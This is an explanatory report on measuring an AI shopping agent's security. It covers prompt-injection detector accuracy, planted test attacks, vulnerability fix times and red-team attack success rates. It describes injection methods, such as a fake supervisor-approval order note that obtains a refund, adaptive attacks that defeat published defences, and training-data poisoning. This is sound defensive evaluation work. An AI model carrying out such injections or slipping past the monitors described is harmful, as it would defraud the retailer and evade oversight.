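A drift statistic compares recent data with data from a reference period. Suppose the retailer tracks the share of orders under $20, and that share rises from 4% to 6% in a week with 125,000 orders. Chance alone would typically move the share by about 0.06 percentage points, so something has changed. The cause could be a fraud ring placing small orders or a back-to-school sale on pencils.

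The odds formula shows why the alarm can't be used to distinguish an attack from a sale. Here, r/f is replaced by the probability of the alarm given an attack divided by its probability given a sale. Both probabilities are close to 1, so the alarm barely changes the odds. If sales and holidays cause eight such shifts a year and attacks cause one, only one drift alarm in nine concerns an attack, and a more sensitive statistic won't change that. The team needs evidence that distinguishes the two, such as the marketing calendar or whether the new orders share delivery addresses. Payment disputes would eventually show which one occurred, but they can take months.

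Many attacks cause no noticeable drift. Four hundred deceptive orders a month are 0.08% of the retailer's orders, and ordinary changes in shopping would hide them. Axelsson also warned that an attacker can gradually train a system that detects unusual behaviour to accept hostile activity as normal. If the retailer updates its reference period every month, a ring that expands slowly never causes much change from one month to the next.

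A change in what customers write can also trigger the other monitors. Shire and Kim ran detectors on harmless text from specialised fields. One had a false-positive rate of 0.2% on medical text and about 25% on legal text, although the legal figure varied widely between training runs. A simpler detector based on word frequencies had no false positives on medical text and a rate of 25% on legal text. If the retailer's customers started quoting consumer law in their complaints, its input classifier might raise many more alerts even if attacks did not increase.

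Falling alert counts are also hard to interpret. In one of the two sets of résumés that Zhang and colleagues studied, the share flagged rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. They suspect that applicants became more cautious, but the share would also have fallen if applicants had learned to hide text better.

### Prompt-injection detectors on realistic traffic

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) reports the test closest to the retailer's situation. It evaluated 15 detectors on the data that agents receive from their tools. Some of the data came from τ-bench, which simulates customer-service agents for a retailer and an airline, and some from AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking and travel tasks. Liu first replayed the correct tool calls for each task with no attack present, so every result was known to be harmless. Liu then planted injections,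 replayed the calls, and counted a result as injected if it had changed. The test also used BIPIA, a benchmark of injected emails, tables and code.

The table lists four of the detectors. It shows false-positive rates at each detector's default threshold and recall at a threshold that produces 1% false positives on the relevant benchmark.

| Detector | False-positive rate, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench |
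|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 11.0% | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 46.2% | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.0% | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.7% | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

False-positive rates across the 15 detectors ranged from zero to over 90%. Detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other, but recall on one benchmark was a poor predictor of recall on another. PIGuard did well on BIPIA because its developers had trained it on 1,116 BIPIA inputs, so its 95.1% on that benchmark overstates how well it would work for a retailer.

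Liu also measured how false alarms add up over a task. The ProtectAI v2 detector flagged 30.1% of harmless results in AgentDojo, but it would have interrupted 69.1% of tasks, because one task involves several results. If errors are independent and the false-positive rate per result is f, a task with n harmless results has a 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ chance of at least one false alarm. If f is 1%, an agent that makes ten tool calls per conversation would have a false alarm in nearly one conversation in ten. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the team says whether it is per message, per tool call or per conversation.

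Some detectors score well partly by picking up on cues other than the attack itself. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied probes on six open models. In the standard test, injections tend to arrive at predictable points in a conversation and make the text longer. A baseline that used only position and length ranked an attack above a harmless case 91% to 98% of the time. When they removed the injection and left the rest of the conversation the same, the standard probes still flagged a median of 80% of cases. Adding such harmless versions and look-alikes to the training data and changing the classifier reduced this to 17%.

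If 1% of tool results contained attacks, the standard probe at its default threshold would send an estimated median of 315,000 results per million to the second check, compared with 74,000 for the improved probe. Because 10,000 of the million would be attacks, at most about 3% of the standard probe's alerts and 14% of the improved probe's could be real attacks.

All of those conversations were simulated. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports false-positive rates of 0%, 4.0%, 5.0% and 5.7% for four detectors on 1,000 real Enron emails, using thresholds set for a competition. At any of the last three rates, a team that screened every message would get more false alarms than it could handle.

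Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 real résumés, 1% of them with hidden text:

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 58.3% | 7.0% |
| PromptGuard | 45.5% | 5.0% |
| DataSentinel | 0.9% | 87.0% |

DataSentinel flagged nearly every résumé, and its precision was slightly worse than random selection. The other two detectors mostly look for explicit instructions, but over 90% of the hidden passages contained none. Applicants had instead hidden lists of skills or made-up experience. Some of this predates language-model screening and could fairly be called keyword stuffing, so the low recall partly reflects a broad definition of prompt injection. The test also included only attacks that both of Zhang and colleagues' own detectors had found, so recall on attacks that those detectors missed is unknown.

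### Microsoft's incident record

Monitors of AI services also have trouble with ordinary failures. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, from June 2020 to February 2024, with the same number from the company's other cloud services. It is the source of the 38.3% figure that Sidhu and colleagues cite.

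| | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Distinct monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Mean time to mitigate, in normalised units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The study's "false alarm rate" is the share of reports that were false, so the monitors' precision was 89.0% for generative AI and 96.2% for other services. Both are far above the 0.7% in the worked example, partly because these monitors combine many events before reporting. Chen and colleagues describe one monitor that raises an incident when more than 4% of a service's calls fail over an hour, an average that a single injected refund would not affect.

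Monitors reported the remaining 61.7% of incidents, but their recall, the share of all failures they caught, could be much lower because the records contain only incidents that somebody or something noticed. Chen and colleagues take the figure for distinct monitors, 25.9, as a sign that generative AI services need more kinds of monitor, but a few monitors that report very often would also lower this ratio.

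The study's explanations for the gap are plausible. Engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service, and 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. A model can also return a bad answer without an error message, so users have to notice the problem. Invalid output like this was the main symptom in 14.5% of the high-severity incidents the study examined closely. These included cases in which a content filter malfunctioned and either let harmful text through or blocked valid requests (3.8% of the total). Judging by the mean times, mitigation took 72% longer than for other services, although the paper gives a ratio of 1.83 elsewhere. Reports from people contributed to the delay because they were more likely than those from monitors to go to the wrong team first.

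The study covers one company, and its incidents are mostly hardware faults, bad configurations and software bugs, with few attacks. Many of the services were in preview, so the differences it found may be due as much to the products being new as to AI. The data end in February 2024, and Microsoft's monitoring may have matured since.

### Planted test events

To measure recall, a team needs to know how many attacks its monitors missed, which it can find out by planting attacks itself. Suppose the retailer's staff send 200 injections to the live agent over a month, using accounts that look like customers', without telling the analysts. They mark the accounts so that no money leaves the company, but keep the same logging and alert rules for them as for all other accounts. If 140 of the injections raise an alert, recall is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 64% to 76%. Recall is separate from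 the attack success rate, because an injection can raise an alert and still obtain a refund.

The interval allows for chance but not for the choice of attacks. Overall recall is a weighted average,

recall = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …,

where each r is the recall for one type of attack and each w is that type's share of real attacks. Planting measures the r values. The w values depend on the attackers. Suppose 140 of the 200 injections reused last year's wording and 133 of them raised alerts (95%), while only 7 of the 60 newly written ones did (12%). If nine in ten real attackers write something new, recall is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.12, or about 20%. Types that nobody thought to plant have no r value at all.

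This effect can be large, as PIGuard's 95.1% and 2.1% show. Axelsson describes an earlier evaluation by a US military research agency, in which experimenters inserted attacks into simulated network traffic. Detection rates fell sharply for attacks that the detectors' designers had not seen. Liu treats all the recall figures in the 2026 tests as upper limits, because the attacks were fixed and a real attacker could adapt to the detector. Results also depend on where staff plant the attacks. Liu put the τ-bench injections in product names, which marketplace sellers write, and notes that placing them in reviews or sellers' messages might have favoured other detectors.

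The retailer should also plant harmless events. For example, a note asking the warehouse to "ignore the previous delivery instructions" tests whether the input classifier flags harmless messages that use the same wording as attacks.

Reviewing a random sample of events that raised no alert can reveal attacks that nobody thought of, but it takes a lot of reading. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that neither of their detectors had flagged and found no hidden text. With 95% confidence, at most about 3% of the unflagged résumés, or about 1,800, contained hidden text. The detectors had found roughly 720 real cases, so their combined recall could have been as low as 29%. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not claim to have measured recall.

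Missed attacks on the agent are harder to find. In the worked example, 30 missed attacks are spread among about 990,000 requests that raised no alert, so an analyst would read about 33,000 ordinary requests for each attack found. The retailer can reduce this work by sampling only conversations that ended in a refund, but that would miss any injection with a different aim, such as getting the agent to reveal another customer's address.

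## Time to fix known weaknesses

Missed attacks are hard to count, but known weaknesses are easy. Each one has a ticket with an opening date and, once engineers have dealt with it, a closing date. Security teams usually calculate four figures from these dates:

- Mean time to fix is the average number of days from opening to closing, for flaws closed in the period.
- The on-time share is the percentage of flaws that engineers close within a deadline, such as 30 days.
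- The backlog is the number of flaws open on a given date.
- The age of open flaws is how long the flaws in the backlog have been waiting, as a mean or a median.

All four are process-health indicators. Time to mitigate is different because it starts when someone detects an incident, and a flaw can stay open for years without anyone exploiting it.

### Flaws that are still open

Suppose the retailer learned of 100 flaws 200 days ago. Engineers closed 60 of them, after 10 days on average, and the other 40 are open. The reported mean time to fix is 10 days because it leaves out the open flaws, which have no closing date. Statisticians call this problem censoring. If engineers closed all 40 today, the mean would be (60 × 10 + 40 × 200)/100, or 86 days, so the true mean will be at least 86 days.

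The error also discourages work on old flaws. Closing one of the 40 raises the reported mean from 10 days to 13. If engineers spend a month closing all 40 and nothing else, that month's mean will be over 200 days, and a board that sees only this figure will think the team has got much slower.

The on-time share avoids the problem if the team divides by every flaw whose deadline has passed, including those still open. If engineers closed all 60 within 30 days, the share is 60% of the 100 flaws but 100% of the closed ones. The median also works here, because it is the day on which engineers closed the 50th flaw, however long the last 40 take.

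The calculation takes one more step when some flaws are newer than others. Suppose the retailer learns of 50 flaws on 1 March and 50 more on 31 March, and takes stock on 30 April. Engineers closed 15 of the first batch and 25 of the second within 30 days of learning of each, so 60% of the 100 flaws were still open after 30 days. Only the first batch has reached 60 days. Engineers closed 14 of its remaining 35 flaws in the second 30 days, so 60% of those stayed open. The estimated share still open after 60 days is therefore 0.60 × 0.60, or 36%. This is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. It assumes that engineers will fix the newer flaws at the same pace as the older ones.

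### How a backlog grows unseen

If 50 flaws arrive each week and engineers close 35, the backlog grows by 15 a week, or 780 in a year. Mean time to fix can stay at 10 days all year if the engineers fix the 35 easiest flaws from each week's arrivals and never return to the other 15. The average age of the open flaws would reveal the growing backlog, since it would reach about 26 weeks by the end of the year.

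If the engineers always fixed the oldest flaw first, a new one would eventually wait behind 780 others, or 22 weeks of work. With the same effort, the team could report a mean time to fix of 10 days or of several months, depending on the order in which it fixes flaws.

A backlog can grow even if security is not getting worse. The number of weaknesses found each week might rise from 35 to 50 only because the retailer bought a better scanner.

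### The flood of 2026

AI models have increased the number of known flaws across the software industry, as a better scanner would for the retailer. Most known software flaws are numbered in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck, a firm that sells vulnerability data, counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to searches with AI. However, some of the long-run growth is administrative. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, notes that more organisations can now issue CVE numbers. Epoch AI, a research group, limits its own analysis to 21 well-known organisations to keep out noisy submissions.

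Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures on what happens to such flaws after discovery. Under its Project Glasswing, AI models search widely used open-source software, and the maintainers of that software, many of them volunteers, receive reports of what the models find. The dashboard by Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
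| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without that review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) used the public ledger behind the dashboard and found only 217 entries with the status "fixed". Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that maintainers had received reports of 4,866 more. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference between 217 and 629 to definitions. The 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while the 217 includes only entries marked "fixed" in the ledger.

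The share fixed is therefore 0.6% (217 of 37,966), 4.3% (217 of 5,083) or 12.4% (629 of 5,087). The lowest figure is VulnCheck's, which divides by all the candidates. Most of those had not reached any maintainer, so it mainly reflects how slowly people can check what the models find. Anthropic itself calls human review the rate-limiting step. Even 12.4% may understate how well maintainers respond. Of the ledger's 7,349 entries, 4,613 appeared after 8 September, so many of the reports had probably been open for less than the 90 days that Anthropic's policy then allowed. A better measure would be the share of reports at least 90 days old that were patched within 90 days.

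The trend is just as ambiguous, because the share of reports patched suggests progress while the growing backlog suggests failure. On 22 May the dashboard showed 1,596 reports and 97 patches, as *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded at the time. By November the share patched had doubled, from 6.1% to 12.4%, but the number of unpatched reports had tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458, a net increase of about 126 a week.

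Part of the change comes from how reports were counted. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the total number of reports fell between October and November because Anthropic stopped counting many duplicates it had found among its own findings, along with some findings it had withdrawn. Removing duplicates is right, but it shrinks the backlog and raises the share patched without any new fixes.

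Invalid reports also distort the figures. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, told followers that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic were not vulnerabilities and that six were real but of low severity. If rejections count as fixes, many bad reports, each rejected within a day, will lower the mean time to fix. The starting date can also be wrong. VulnCheck found that patches for several flaws in the ledger came out before Anthropic reported them, which gives a negative time to fix.

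Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared. Its dashboard describes patches as "only a lagging indicator of progress" because they take a long time to create. Patches lag discovery, but for a company that runs the software, a patch comes before the harm it might prevent, and it can prevent that harm only if somebody installs it. The retailer normally measures its time to fix from the patch's release, so its figures leave out the months a maintainer needed to create the patch.

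A week after VulnCheck's review, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the time before Anthropic publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic's reason is that other models are increasingly likely to find the same bug. The change is sensible if that is true, but a serious flaw fixed on day 60 will count as late under the new policy, so the share of flaws that maintainers fix on time may well fall in 2027 even if they work faster.

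### How soon attackers use a flaw

Attackers use few of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) lists 495 flaws whose first known exploitation was in the first half of 2026, equal to about 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in those months. The figure was 1.9% a year earlier. KIberblick repeats the 1.4% figure for November.

This is a ratio of two flows, not the share of new flaws that attackers will eventually exploit. Many of the 495 were old, and attackers have had only weeks to exploit many of the new flaws, so the data are again censored. A sudden rise in publications immediately lowers the ratio. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that over one year published flaws rose 105% and additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. The ratio fell by a third even though attackers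 were using more flaws than before. Zero Day Clock deliberately does not divide one count by the other.

Both counts of exploitation are also minimums. In *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, Baines (2026) describes putting deliberately vulnerable copies of a medical records system online in November. Over 23 days, attackers exploited eight of the system's flaws, including five within 24 hours after each flaw received its CVE number, and none of the eight was on the government's list.

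The mean time to exploit a flaw does not, alone, show how often attackers get in before a patch exists. Kutscher cites Mandiant's estimate that this mean fell to minus seven days in 2025, and concludes that attackers routinely get in before the patch. But the mean would also be minus seven if attackers exploited nine flaws 20 days after the patch and one flaw 250 days before it. In that case, a company that patched within two weeks would have been ahead of them nine times out of ten.

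The distribution is more useful. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full text of the same study, sorts the 495 flaws by the time from publication to the first known exploitation:

| First known exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year after | 148 | 30% |

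If a patch is available on the day a flaw is published, a company that installs every patch within 31 days would fix 304 of these flaws, or 61%, before the first known attack. Cutting the delay to one day would add at most 75 more. No patching speed would have prevented the first attack on the remaining 116, although fast patching would still have shortened the company's exposure to later attackers. For those flaws, the company depends on other controls, such as limits on what a compromised web server can reach.

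Patch speed is thus a reasonable leading indicator for much of the risk from ordinary software flaws, though further speedups quickly become less useful once the worst delays are gone. Patching faster may be becoming more useful, since VulnCheck found that the median time to exploitation had shortened, and the OpenEMR attacks fit that trend.

### Which flaws to fix first

A team that cannot fix every flaw has to choose which to fix first. Teams usually rank flaws by severity, a score from 0 to 10 for how much damage a flaw could do and how easy it is to exploit. The alternative is to rank them by how likely they are to be exploited. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), itself a machine learning model, estimates each day the probability that someone will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days.

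Severity alone is a poor guide to which flaws to fix first when so many score highly. Hinton reports that Microsoft's October 2026 release covered 1,415 flaws, including 85 critical ones and one that attackers had already exploited. Ratings also depend on who gives them. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Anthropic's Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

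The likelihood of exploitation doesn't account for the damage, so the two should be combined into an expected loss. Suppose one flaw has a severity of 9.8 and a 0.1% chance of exploitation, and would cost the retailer $500,000 if exploited. Another has a severity of 6.5 and a 40% chance, and would cost $20,000. The expected losses are $500 and $8,000, so the retailer should fix the second flaw first. A mean time to fix that weights the two equally would improve by the same amount whichever flaw the retailer fixed a day sooner.

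EPSS learns from observed exploitation, and it estimates the probability that a flaw will be exploited against anyone, not against this retailer. It also scores only flaws with a CVE number. Weaknesses in the retailer's own models, such as a fraud classifier that treats small orders from old accounts as safe, don't have one.

### What it means to fix a model

Suppose a tester obtains an undue refund by writing in an order note that a supervisor has already approved it. The retailer opens a ticket and has several ways to close it:

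| Fix | Time to apply | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that blocks the phrase | An hour | An attacker rewords the note |
| New instruction in the agent's prompt | A day | The model sometimes ignores it, or refuses customers who are owed money |
| Narrower permissions, with a person approving refunds over $20 | A week | Attackers take many small refunds |
| Retraining the language model | Months, and only if the supplier agrees | Behaviour changes elsewhere |
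| Rollback to an earlier version | Minutes, if the supplier still offers one | Old weaknesses return, perhaps including this one |

The times are invented, but in practice the quickest fixes do tend to be the narrowest. A patch for ordinary software can remove a whole class of attack, though patches are sometimes incomplete. If a program crashes on messages that are too long, a length check stops every such message, whatever it contains. A wording filter blocks only the phrasings it matches, and the model remains as vulnerable as before to the same request phrased differently. Tighter permissions come closest to an ordinary patch, because the $20 limit holds however the attacker phrases the request.

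Mean time to fix looks better when a team adds a filter instead of changing permissions, because the filter is faster to add. The team can lower the mean further by opening a separate ticket for each wording it filters. If 20 filters take an hour each and one permission change takes 20 days, the mean is about one day, even though nearly all the security improvement came from the permission change.

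If the ring has poisoned the fraud classifier's training data, rolling back to an earlier version stops the damage quickly, provided that version is clean. But the altered records are still in the data store, and next month's retraining will reintroduce the flaw. The flaw is fixed only when engineers have removed the records and retrained the model.

Closing a ticket therefore shows only that somebody made a change, and variants of the attack may still work. The retailer would learn more by keeping the ticket open until testers have tried new wordings against the fix. It should also record in the ticket which version of the model the testers used, and reopen the ticket when a new version is released.

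## Results of attack tests

Testers who try new wordings against a fix are running a small attack test, and the retailer can run such tests regularly as a measurement. A red team is a group of people who attack a system as an outsider would, but with the owner's permission. An automated attack suite is a program that does the same with stored attacks or new ones it composes. The retailer can use either to measure the attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks that achieve their aim.

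### From an exercise to an indicator

The rate means little until the retailer has decided what its attackers want, what access they have and how much effort they can make. Attackers of the agent might want a refund they are not owed and another customer's address. They might have an ordinary customer account and be unable to see the agent's prompt. They might make up to 50 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, where a scenario is one goal in one setting, such as a refund claim for a parcel that arrived safely.

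Testers then attack a copy of the agent that has the same model version, prompt, tools and refund check as the live one. They should score the attempts from the payment records, because the agent may promise a refund that the refund check then blocks. Suppose the agent requests 80 undue refunds in 2,000 attempts and the check stops 76 of them. The attack success rate is 4% against the agent alone and 0.2% against the whole system. The retailer should report both figures, because the difference between them depends on one check.

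The test becomes an indicator when the retailer repeats it after each change to the model, prompt, tools or permissions. Each run needs enough attempts to tell a real change in the attack success rate from chance. If the rate falls from 6% to 3% with 100 attempts per run, successful attacks drop from six to three, which could easily be chance. With 500 attempts per run, the same fall is a drop from 30 to 15, which would rarely happen by chance.

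The settings also have to stay the same. Anthropic gives an example in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the document of test results published with the model). Gray Swan, a security firm that tests Anthropic's models, found that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" had used extended reasoning because a default setting had changed.

### How many attempts the attacker gets

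If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p at 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% for an attacker who tries ten times and 87% for one who tries 200 times. The retailer could truthfully report any of these three percentages for the same agent, so an attack success rate should be reported with the number of attempts. The relevant rate depends on how many times a real attacker can try. Locking an account after three odd refund claims would help, unless the attacker can easily open new accounts.

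Attempts are rarely independent, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. For example, two agents could each have 1% of attacks against them succeed. If every attempt on the first agent has a 1% chance of success in any scenario, 200 attempts at each scenario would break about 87% of them. If attacks on the second agent always succeed in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the rest, an attacker breaks 1% of scenarios however many attempts are allowed. A team would fix these two agents in very different ways, but can't tell them apart from the per-attempt rate.

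VentureBeat reports injection test results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If attempts were independent, 25 would have been enough to reach 99%, so some scenarios must have been highly resistant.

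With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%, compared with 78.6% without them. These percentages match 8 and 11 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's computer-use test in September had 14 scenarios. If the February test did too, the apparent benefit of the safeguards is a difference of three scenarios.

### When every attempt fails

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The upper end of the 95% interval is therefore about 1%. For n attempts without a success, it is roughly 3/n.

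If 1% of attempts succeed, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A test of 300 attempts with no successes is compatible with that rate, and thus with an agent that a persistent attacker would probably defeat. To show that an attacker with 200 attempts has less than a 5% chance of success, the retailer would need to establish a success rate below about 0.026%, which would take nearly 12,000 attempts without a success.

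Even that assumes 12,000 separate trials. If the 300 attempts were 30 rewordings of each of ten ideas, and rewording made little difference, the testers effectively ran about ten trials, and the upper bound is 26%. The bound also applies only to attacks like those the testers tried. Three hundred failed injections in English are weak evidence about injections in Polish, or about an attacker who finds a part of the order form that nobody tested.

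### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test set is a list of previously collected attacks. It is easy to rerun and lets developers compare successive versions of a system, but they may tune their defence to the list, sometimes unintentionally. An adaptive attacker studies the defence, watches how it responds and changes the attack accordingly.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters for 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Three were additions to the prompt, three were models trained on earlier attacks, four were detectors, and two relied on a secret that the attacker presumably did not know. The researchers followed each defence's original evaluation and added some benchmarks. For each defence, they chose the type of attack they thought most likely to work and gave it ample computing power. They also ran a competition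 with over 500 human participants. They checked successful attacks by hand, because the models often used for scoring make mistakes and attackers can fool them.

Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the prompt-based defences had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's stored attacks, but the adaptive attack beat both more than 95% of the time. For Meta SecAlign, one of the specially trained models, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, the detector whose recall varied widely in Liu's tests, did better than the other three detectors, but attacks still succeeded against it 71% of the time. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

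Some of the conditions favoured the attacker. The automated attack on the detectors received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which the retailer would not show to its customers. Several hundred competitors can also put in far more work than one criminal is likely to for a $100 refund. However, secrecy gave only limited protection. Against a defence called MELON, the automated attack reached a 76% success rate with no knowledge of how the defence worked, and 95% with full knowledge.

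Nasr and colleagues tested whether anyone could break each defence, and deliberately did not study how hard that was. They also warn against comparing the 12 results, because the benchmarks differed. Their results are best read as evidence about the original evaluations, which had made weak defences look almost perfect.

### The same models against a stronger attacker

Developers have since adopted some of this advice. Anthropic cites the paper in its September card, warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and reports results from Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan had trained it on those scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it against the newer ones without retraining. Gray Swan later built a stronger version, trained for longer on a wider range of attacks.

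The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against models using extended reasoning, without the probes that Anthropic uses to detect injections.

| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% |

The ranking changed as well as the scores. Opus 5 fell from second best to worst, so a company choosing between it and Fable 5.1 based on the earlier scores would have picked Opus 5, which did worse against the better attacker.

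A result of zero calls for the same caution. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on a test in which no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 2.3%. For the similar browser test in its September card, Anthropic developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then applied them to newer ones, so the attacks were not adapted to the models tested. The stronger coding attacker found at least one successful attack on Opus 5 in all 40 scenarios, even with the probes switched on. This makes "solved" premature, though it does not refute the browser result, because coding and browsing are different settings and the browser test included a further safeguard that blocks dangerous actions.

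Anthropic calls the coding test highly permissive. Shade had practised on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker usually does not know exactly what the target looks like and is more likely to be detected after repeated attempts. The absolute rates therefore poorly predict what would happen to a customer. The retailer's deployment may be at higher risk than most in one respect, because anyone can open an account and practise on its agent.

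### Results for Claude Fable 5.1

The September figures are for a recent model but not the newest, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Each cell below gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 200 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
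| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Computer use, Shade | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browser, attacks developed on Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

The safeguards in the first three rows are the probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, the safeguards also include a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

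Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut the share of successful attempts by more than three-quarters but fully protected only two of the 38 scenarios. They would seriously hinder an attacker who gets one attempt, but an attacker who gets 200 would usually still succeed, only more slowly, unless someone noticed the failures. The value of the probes therefore depends on the alert process, because a blocked attempt helps most when an analyst sees it and shuts the attacker out before many more attempts.

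The coding tests measured two models together, because Anthropic's system passes requests that look like hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks came through it. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 3/n rule would put Fable 5.1's own rate of successful attacks below about 0.1%, but a classifier had selected those requests, and they may have been easier to resist. The 56.87% figure is a fair measure of the combined system that customers use.

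A separate benchmark from Gray Swan consists of attacks that people submitted in public competitions. When Fable 5.1 ran without safeguards specific to injection, an attacker's chance of success was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. Most other developers' models had rates between 24% and 53% at 15 attempts, although Gray Swan may have tested them with different safeguards.

A benchmark can change while keeping the same name. The Decoder gives Opus 5's attack success rate at 15 attempts as 2.0%, and Anthropic's September card gives 4.8%. Between the two reports, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. A company tracking this rate for its supplier's model would have seen the model appear more than twice as vulnerable, though probably only the test had changed.

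None of these tests involved the retailer's agent, which has its own prompt, tools and refund limit. The supplier's figures can help the retailer choose a model, but the retailer still has to run its own tests.

### Effort to a first success

With enough attempts, the attack success rate often approaches 100% and can then no longer be used to tell a weak system from a stronger one. A team can instead measure the expert hours, attempts or money needed for a first success.

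The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its red team takes to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a general way around a model's safety rules. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. The UK government's announcement of the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The red team still found some way past the protections of every system it tested, so a success rate that recorded only whether it eventually got through would have shown no progress.

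Time to a successful attack is censored when testers give up, just as time to fix is censored when flaws remain open. Suppose six testers attack the retailer's agent for up to 40 hours each. Four succeed, after 3, 5, 9 and 14 hours, and the other two use all 40 hours without success. The mean of the four successful times is under eight hours, but it leaves out the 80 hours spent by the other two testers. Dividing all 111 hours by the four successes gives about 28 hours per success. This assumes that the chance of success stays constant from hour to hour, which is doubtful if testers learn as they go or run out of ideas.

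At $100 an hour, 28 hours of work cost $2,800, far more than a single $100 refund. But if the same trick keeps working, the attacker breaks even at the 28th refund and profits from every one after that. The retailer should therefore also record how many times testers can reuse a successful attack before somebody stops it. A universal jailbreak may take hours to discover but only seconds to reuse, especially once somebody has posted the wording online.

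Effort figures also go out of date as attackers get better tools. If a program can make attempts at five cents each and 1% of them succeed, the average cost of a first success is $5, no matter how long a person would need. A team that reports expert hours should say what software the experts had, and repeat the test when better software appears, even if its own system has not changed.

### Models that recognise a test

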